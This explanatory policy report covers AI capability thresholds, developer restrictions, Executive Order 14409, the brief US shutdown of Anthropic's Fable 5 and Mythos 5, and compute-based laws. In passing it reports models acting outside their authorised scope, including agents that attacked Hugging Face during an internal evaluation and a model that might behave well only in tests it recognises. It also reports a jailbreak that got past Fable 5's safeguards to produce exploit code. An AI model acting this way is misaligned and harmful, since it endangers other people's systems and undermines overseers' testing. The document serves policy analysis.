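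There are also signs of growing misuse. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the rise may come from victims being quicker to recognise or report such attacks, and "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a well-written email to an attack that an agent ran by itself. It is also unclear how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. How well current models do against alert human defenders, and how much they add to what skilled criminals can already do, remains uncertain.

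In biology, the evidence is strong only for AI models' knowledge. Desk studies show that novices can use this knowledge to write better plans, but the only large laboratory trial was still too small, and is now too old, to show how much it helps them carry out those plans. Whether laboratory skill would lead to a working weapon can only be inferred, because testing it would be unethical.

Cyber attacks happen every day, so real cases might settle the question in cyber security, but major biological attacks are too rare for that. Suppose AI doubled the yearly chance of a major biological attack from 1% to 2%. The chance of a decade without one would fall only from about 90% to 82%, so ten years without an attack would be very weak evidence that AI had made no difference. Laboratory trials are more informative but slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session,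 and by then newer models had replaced the ones they tested.

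## Capability thresholds and the restrictions they trigger

AI developers release new models faster than researchers can finish conclusive trials of the old ones, so several companies have decided in advance how to respond to worrying test results. They use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger set safeguards or limits once a model reaches them or the developer can no longer rule out that it has. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) names three such frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

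### From a test to a restriction

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a typical example. The company's framework had already set two thresholds for cyber security abilities, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes tests, chosen by OpenAI, in which the model looked for ways to attack the web browsers Chromium and Firefox. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. From this result, OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the Critical threshold.

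Finally, the developer applies the safeguards that its framework sets for the model's level. OpenAI's framework calls for adequate safeguards before the release of a model at High, and also during development for a model at Critical. Without them, OpenAI is supposed to withhold the model. Sol's safeguards included training to refuse attackers' requests, and filters that check an answer as the model writes it. If a filter detects a possible violation, it can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

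Comparing a result with the threshold is often the weakest step. Sol failed to complete an attack "under the conditions tested", but it might have succeeded with a better harness or a larger budget. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It cited this uncertainty as one reason for releasing Sol in stages.

### Acting when a level "cannot be ruled out"

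Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes restricted a model without proof that it had reached a threshold, because they could not rule out that it had. This choice matters a lot when evidence is as uncertain as that from the laboratory trial of 153 novices. The trial's pooled estimate was that AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.4, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and more than a doubling.

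Suppose a company has set its threshold at a doubling of that chance. The interval includes both no effect and a doubling, so the result does not prove the model dangerous, which would require a lower limit above 2, or clear it, which would require an upper limit below 2. The company will release the model if it restricts only models proven dangerous, but will hold it back if it restricts every model it cannot clear.

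The second rule moves the burden of proof from the people who suspect danger to the developer. It also gives the developer a reason to pay for larger trials, because small trials produce wide confidence intervals that make danger hard to rule out. Under a rule that requires proof of danger, those wide intervals let a company release more models by testing less.

Nobody can rule out an ability with complete certainty, so the company also has to decide how much doubt to accept. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the ability, *L* the loss that a precaution would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worthwhile on average if

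*p* > *C* / *L*

If a filter would prevent a loss 100 times its cost, a 1% chance of that loss is enough to justify it. Withholding the whole model costs much more, and if the preventable loss is only four times that cost, the chance must exceed 25%. A company can therefore reasonably add filters on slight evidence but require much better evidence before withholding a model. OpenAI and Anthropic give no such probability in their frameworks, so outsiders cannot tell how much doubt they mean by "cannot rule out".

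The rule becomes stricter over time as models saturate the tests. A model that passes every task has at least the ability the test covers, but the test can't measure how much more it has. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks every time, so AISI could no longer use those tasks to rule out a higher level of ability.

### Four decisions by developers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In one Anthropic trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the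 threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

The restrictions on Claude Opus 4 were mild, and anyone could still use the model. Anthropic added filters against a narrow class of requests about weapons and protected the model's parameters better against theft, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held them. Anthropic's own leaders made the decision, and they kept the ordinary safeguards for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which came out the same day.

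OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. The company treated the system as "High" in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It added trained refusals, always-on filters, and penalties for users who broke the rules. An internal safety group advised the company's leaders, who made the decision. The laboratory trial with novices that summer was too small to show whether either company's caution had been right.

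Anthropic went much further in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Most people could not use the model at all, even for work unrelated to security. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. AISI's tests also showed that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network.

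GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" in cyber security. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out this level and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

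OpenAI therefore sold a model it had rated at its highest danger level more widely than Anthropic had released Mythos Preview. If the safeguards work, the public gets the benefits of the model without its most dangerous skills. OpenAI based the decision on its own tests of the model and its safeguards. AISI later found that Astra broke into a hardened network in every run it completed, which supports the high rating but does not show how well the public version's safeguards work.

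In each of these cases the developer tested its own model, interpreted the results and chose the restriction. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given the record of such checks in other industries. They want independent auditors to have access to confidential information, and to examine how companies use models internally as well as what they sell. They also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which could happen within days of a change to a model. The strictest audits they describe, in which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

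### A model held back for its behaviour

OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI based the decision on how the model tended to behave, whereas capability thresholds concern what a model can do. The model's predecessor was already at the highest cyber level, so a test of ability alone would have given OpenAI little reason to treat the new model differently.

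Vetting customers can keep a capable model away from criminals, but it doesn't protect honest customers from a model that attacks computers nobody told it to touch. The developer has to retrain such a model or limit what it can do on its own. It is also harder to set a threshold for behaviour than for capability, because a model may behave well throughout a test that it recognises. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

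### Anthropic's pledge and its threshold for AI research

In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's abilities. The company dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

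The change weakens the link between a threshold and a restriction. The decision to pause depended only on the model and the safeguards under the old policy, but now it also depends on rivals, and the company is least likely to pause when competition is closest. Anthropic can still restrict a model voluntarily, as it did with Mythos Preview less than two months later.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The company has assessed this partly by asking whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. In August 2026 it still did not believe this had happened, but METR later concluded that the public version of that assessment understated the acceleration.

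METR estimates that the pace of progress has doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Causes other than AI account for about 20% of the increase. At the top of the range, those causes alone would have made progress 1.4 times as fast (1 + 0.2 × 2), so AI multiplied the pace by about 2.1 (3 / 1.4). The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of the range and about 1.7 for a doubling. Anthropic's view that AI has probably not doubled the pace is therefore defensible. But the adjusted range of 1.2 to 2.1 still includes a doubling, so a company that acts whenever it cannot rule out having crossed a threshold would have to treat this one as crossed.

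### Executive Order 14409

The US government tested frontier models before 2026, but only by agreement with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, expanded these agreements in May. According to NIST (2026), developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards so it can measure the underlying ability, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

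President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, added a formal threshold. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one would have given the government 90 days with each model. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that Trump had planned to sign on 21 May but postponed because he did not want to endanger the US lead over China.

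The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out the process:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of advanced cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
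3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

The order places the 30 days before release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public may therefore have to wait longer, and the order sets no limit on that wait. The process is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. The order covers only cyber abilities, so a model with expert skill in virology but little in hacking would not qualify.

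The order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The briefing warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The NSA director both sets and applies the standard, with no outside check, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

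A secret threshold makes it hard for developers to plan. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that US export rules, by contrast, have for decades included public limits, such as encryption key length, even though the government's methods of assessment were classified. A company can look up such a limit before it designs a product. Publishing the cyber tests themselves would be riskier, since developers could train models on them.

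The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline. Yet companies were in Washington on 4 August to review what *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) calls the current draft. The agencies most likely had a complete version by the deadline but had not settled it with the companies. The White House had no plans to publish the framework.

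### The Commerce Department and Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power against Anthropic. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

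On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the directive itself and that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

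A jailbreak, rather than a new test score, triggered the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past the model's safeguards, and it then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks.

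Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same attack code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small older models. If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no additional capability. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but outsiders can check it because many of those models are public. The government has not published evidence against it. Officials may have worried less about this jailbreak than about what a more skilled attacker might find next.

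Anthropic designed its safeguards to tolerate such failures. Its filters deliberately block many harmless requests that look slightly suspicious, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them should reach only harmless material. The company thinks the Amazon jailbreak was a minor one of this kind. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes it less clear why the old ones had justified a shutdown.

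The Commerce Department eased its controls in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He let the company restore Mythos 5 to some US companies and federal agencies, roughly 100 according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale has four criteria:

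- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little skill and effort a person needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

Such a scale would work like a capability threshold for failed safeguards, because companies and officials could agree in advance which scores should lead to a new filter and which to a shutdown. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first criterion. The companies would still have to agree on how to weigh the four criteria.

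### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organisations. This time the government asked rather than ordered. The Information reported, according to TechSpot, that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had raised concerns.

Accounts differ on who chose the users. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) says the government approved each partner individually. Fortune (2026) reports both that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback, and that the government had approved the first users, which helps to reconcile the two accounts. OpenAI could in theory have ignored the feedback, but what had just happened to Anthropic gave it a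 reason not to.

No published threshold explains this restriction. OpenAI had judged Sol below Critical, and the agencies had not yet finished the tests the executive order required. The limits also applied to Terra and Luna, the cheaper and less capable models in the same series. OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but argued that they should not become the norm because they keep the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The administration approved a broad release after less than two weeks, and OpenAI began it on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026).

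| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409; the Federal Register publishes it on 5 June |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals; Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for about 100 US organisations; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
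| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI begins the public release of GPT-5.6 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the agencies' tests and framework |

Reports differ on when the shutdown ended. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that Fable 5 was widely available on the night of 30 June, but Anthropic announced that day that it would return on 1 July. The controls therefore lasted 18 days and the public shutdown 19, the figure De Mooy uses.

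### Why laws count computing power and revenue

Legislators have mostly avoided capability thresholds. Their laws usually identify powerful models by training compute, the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, and some also take account of the developer's revenue. For common language models, a rough estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^25 operations. A developer can work this out before training begins and knows which duties will apply. A capability test requires a finished model, and the developer and the regulator may disagree about the result.

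Revenue limits spare universities and small companies the cost of compliance, but they also exempt small companies that can rent enough computing power to build a dangerous model, or modify an open-weight one.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and of others that the European Commission designates | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
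| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above the same levels of compute and revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

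Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, but it can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, input types, results on capability benchmarks and number of users.

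California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets developers decide whether to release a model. If a serious incident creates an imminent danger of death or injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, which has no such ban. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also uses compute and revenue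 to decide which developers it covers.

### How reasoning at run time weakens the compute threshold

Training compute was a fairly good guide to ability when developers improved models mainly by making them larger and giving them more data. Reasoning models can also improve by using more compute on each answer. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^15 operations to write 10,000 tokens and 2 × 10^18 to write 10 million. The longer answer takes a thousand times as much compute and may be far better, but the model's training compute is the same.

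On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 62.7% with maximum effort, both in the Standard harness. A law based on training compute treats both settings as the same model. A user can also run many attempts and keep the best, or give the model better tools, without adding to the training compute that the law counts.

Developers also train models to reason well. The EU and California count this additional training, but it may add much more to a model's ability than to its total compute. In Epoch AI's comparison, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as older kinds of model, a change that someone counting only operations could easily have missed.

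Toh and Jain note that training methods also become more efficient, which changes the link between compute and ability. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 would take 10^25 in 2026 and half that in 2027, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because systems that are no longer near the frontier may cross it. Toh and Jain recommend that compute set only the minimum level of control, and that tests of dangerous abilities matter most for the strongest models.

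California's law brings in capability thresholds indirectly. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company chooses the thresholds itself, but the state can fine it for not following its framework. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

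## The argument for restricting deployment early

California's law, like the New York law that takes effect in January, leaves developers to decide when a model is safe to release. Advocates of early restriction want limits that depend on what a model can do, or probably will do soon, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI systems match experts, or soon will, in abilities that can cause grave harm.
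2. These abilities grow faster than governments make laws.
3. Some harms cannot be undone, and neither can some releases.
4. A restriction on release would reach the danger.
5. Acting too late costs more than acting too early.

Supporters of early restriction conclude that developers and governments should restrict models based on their measured or forecast abilities, before anyone observes harm. Someone could accept the first three premises and still oppose a particular restriction because it would fail to address the danger or because its drawbacks would be too great.

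### Expert ability that can cause grave harm

The best support for the first premise comes from cyber security. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert tasks in April 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra later broke into a hardened simulated network in all 12 runs. These results have changed minds in government. Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI before Anthropic announced Mythos. In biology the premise depends much more on the words "or soon will", because the evidence that models help novices with laboratory work is still weak.

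Critics can reply that if expert-level hacking ability were as dangerous as advocates of restriction claim, it should have caused some grave harm by now. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading AI companies had caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

Advocates can fairly answer that few people have had full use of these abilities. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. But this answer makes the premise hard to refute, since advocates can count attacks as proof of danger and their absence as proof that the restrictions worked. Open-weight models will provide a fairer test. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. If they do,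 and serious attacks don't increase, the premise will look much weaker.

### Laws that take longer than models

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, 63 months later. The original proposal had no such rules. Lawmakers added them during negotiations, largely after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

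California was faster but needed two attempts. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's replacement bill, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, 23 months after he introduced the first. The delay also produced a weaker law. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, a way to shut models down, and clearer legal liability, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, while SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish information.

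METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. At that rate, they grow about 10-fold in 23 months and 500-fold in 63. At the more recent rate of doubling every four months, they grow about 54-fold in 23 months. METR measured a rise from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours, more than 270-fold, between March 2023 and March 2026, while the EU was still finishing its law and preparing to enforce it.

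In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend some of the measures he had vetoed. Unless two thirds of legislators voted to treat it as urgent, a bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, nearly four years after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

The US Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared a committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

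But lawmaking is slow partly by design, to give lawmakers time to find mistakes. A law that takes five years to pass may take as long to repair, so a rushed law based on a wrong forecast could do damage for years. Governments can also act quickly without new laws, as the US Commerce Department did when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models three days after their release.

That order also supports legislating early, because officials had no published standard for it and gave Anthropic no details of their concern. A legislature can decide in advance who may restrict a model, what evidence they need and what right of appeal applies, and leave the technical details to an agency that can update them. Two bills in Congress work this way. One would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules within 90 days, and the other would let a new government department adjust its compute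 threshold every year.

This answer is persuasive but supports only part of the conclusion. Slow lawmaking is a reason to create powers before an emergency, though not necessarily to use them before anyone observes harm.

### Harms and releases that cannot be undone

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so a mistaken decision to release one is permanent, even if everyone later agrees it was wrong. Deaths and the escape of a contagious virus are also permanent.

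Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months on its capabilities index. Haigh's forecast implies a longer lag in cyber security, between 4 and 15 months after Astra's release in September 2026. An average over many benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to the lag in the ability that matters for a particular danger.

The lag limits what a restriction on closed models can achieve. If a company withholds a model in January and another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model in July, the restriction has delayed public access to that capability by six months at most. That delay can still be valuable. If software makers can use the withheld model to fix 10% of their remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 27% of the flaws after three months and 47% after six. Project Glasswing aimed to give defenders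 this kind of head start.

Closed models also give early warning, because open-weight models will probably be able to complete the same dangerous tasks within about a year. Governments could use that time to decide whether to allow anyone to publish open-weight models that can do this. But a national law would bind only developers within its reach, and Anthropic found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could already identify the vulnerabilities that had helped trigger the American shutdown.

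The usual argument for caution is that a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one. However, withholding a model can still cause permanent harm. If it would have helped researchers find a drug a year sooner, patients who die during that year don't benefit from its later release. The argument is most convincing for open-weight models with skills whose misuse could kill many people, and weak for a closed model that a developer can monitor and switch off.

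### Whether limits on release reach the danger

The most serious objection to the argument is that companies use their most capable models before they sell them, and sometimes never sell them. A restriction on release does nothing about theft of an unreleased model, an agent that attacks other computers during a test, or AI that speeds up the development of still more capable AI.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack began during an internal evaluation and that the agents used two OpenAI models, one an advanced internal prototype.

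Even the bill introduced after the attack might not have covered it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its responsibility for the attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain serious incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

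The bill's revenue test may leave another gap. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill applies only if an operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If the law treated each model as a separate system, a new model would be exempt in its first year, when the least is known about it.

Limits on release can also widen the gap between the systems a company has and those the public knows about. Suppose a company withholds a model for six months while it continues to improve its internal systems, whose time horizon doubles every four months. By the end, their time horizon would be 2.8 times that of the withheld model. Outsiders would be studying and preparing for much weaker systems than those the company was already using.

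Advocates of early restrictions can reply that much of the danger comes from people outside the company that built the model. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital's computers can't use a model that only its developer can run. Release also brings in the revenue that pays for training larger models, so a company that expects a regulator to block a release has a reason to make the model safer first.

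To address the other dangers, the restriction has to cover more than release. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules from Obernolte and Trahan's draft, would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The premise then holds for a measure broader than a deployment restriction.

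Restrictions on a company's internal use of a model are harder to enforce than restrictions on release, because few people can see what the company runs internally. Officials would need auditors with access to the company's computers, or employees willing to report violations. METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that a company can open its internal work to outsiders, though the public saw little of the evidence.

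### The cost of being late and the cost of being early

A restriction can prevent harm, but it also has a cost, and policymakers must choose before they know whether the model is dangerous. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the model would lead to a disaster if nobody restricted it
- *L* be the loss from that disaster
- *C* be the cost of an early restriction, such as delayed products and research
- *r* be the share of the loss that an early restriction would prevent
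- *s* be the share that a later restriction, imposed after the first signs of harm, would still prevent

The expected cost of acting early is *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The expected cost of waiting is *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, if the cost of the later restriction itself is small enough to ignore. Acting early is cheaper if

*p* × (*r* − *s*) × *L* > *C*

In an invented example, a model has a 2% chance of leading to a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Withholding it for six months costs $10 billion and prevents 60% of the loss, while restricting it later prevents 20%. The first row of the table shows the result, and each other row changes one number.

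| Assumptions | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $18 billion | $16 billion | Waiting |
| Chance of disaster is 5% | $30 billion | $40 billion | Acting early |
| Chance of disaster is 0.1% | $10.4 billion | $0.8 billion | Waiting |
| Disaster costs $2 trillion | $26 billion | $32 billion | Acting early |
| Early restriction prevents only 30% | $24 billion | $16 billion | Waiting |
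| Restriction costs only $1 billion | $9 billion | $16 billion | Acting early |

With the starting figures, the two choices cost the same when the chance of disaster is 2.5%. That chance usually determines the result, because people disagree about it far more than about the cost of a six-month delay. As the chance of disaster rises from 0.1% to 10%, the expected benefit of acting early rises from $0.4 billion to $40 billion.

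The case for restricting early also depends on the difference between *r* and *s*. If a restriction does not address the danger, perhaps because the danger comes from internal use, *r* − *s* may be close to zero, and even a high chance of disaster would not justify restricting early. If the first signs of harm are mild and come early, *s* may be almost as large as *r*, and little is lost by waiting. Cyber attacks could give such a warning, but a pandemic might be well under way before anyone recognised that AI had played a part.

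This comparison also shows how an imperfect test can justify a restriction. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that a model would lead to a disaster. They then give it a test that 80% of such models and 20% of harmless ones would pass. If the model passes, the chance rises to 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.198), or about 3.9%. That is above the break-even point of 2.5%, so acting early is now the better choice, even though the model is still about 96% likely to be harmless. But officials learn almost nothing from a pass if nearly every new model passes.

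One objection is that a large enough loss can justify any restriction. If the disaster cost $1,000 trillion, several times the world's yearly output, the break-even chance would be only 0.0025%. No test can distinguish that chance from one ten times smaller, so test results would no longer affect the decision. Early restriction would also produce many false alarms. At a break-even point of 2.5%, officials who restricted models just above it would be wrong about 39 times out of 40, and companies and voters might stop believing their warnings before a dangerous model appeared.

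Advocates can respond by choosing mild, temporary restrictions. A one-month delay does much less harm than a permanent ban, and officials can use the month for further tests that change *p*. This response is sound if the delay ends. But it means the premise is not true in general, because whether restricting too late does more harm than restricting too early depends on the restriction and the model.

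### How advocates have used capability evidence

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that gathered more than 30,000 signatures. It called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. As evidence, it stated that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", citing GPT-4's technical report among other sources. That report claimed that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but this ranking depended on an unusually weak comparison group.

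The letter therefore barely explained why its broad claim about ability justified a broad restriction. It named no dangerous task and no result that would have shown a pause to be unnecessary. Companies did not pause, and they have since sold many models that are more powerful without a catastrophe. Yet the letter was right to expect rapid progress, and its proposed pause on training would also have covered models that companies use only internally.

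Later documents make the case more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may therefore adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof may leave people unprotected. Advocates of restriction often quote the point about waiting, but the dilemma favours neither side, and the report does not recommend particular policies.

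Capability thresholds can ease the dilemma, but only if the evidence arrives in time, which the laboratory trial of 153 novices did not.

Newsom had already accepted much of the argument when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", but he feared that the bill would hold back useful innovation. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, argued that policymakers can rely on evidence other than past harm, such as experiments, simulations and experience with other technologies. For example, it noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great damage.

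The comparison is only partly fair, because physicists can calculate the energy of an explosion, but nobody can calculate how many attacks would follow from a score on a virology test. The experts used it to support only modest measures. They recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, which are worthwhile even if the chance of disaster is small.

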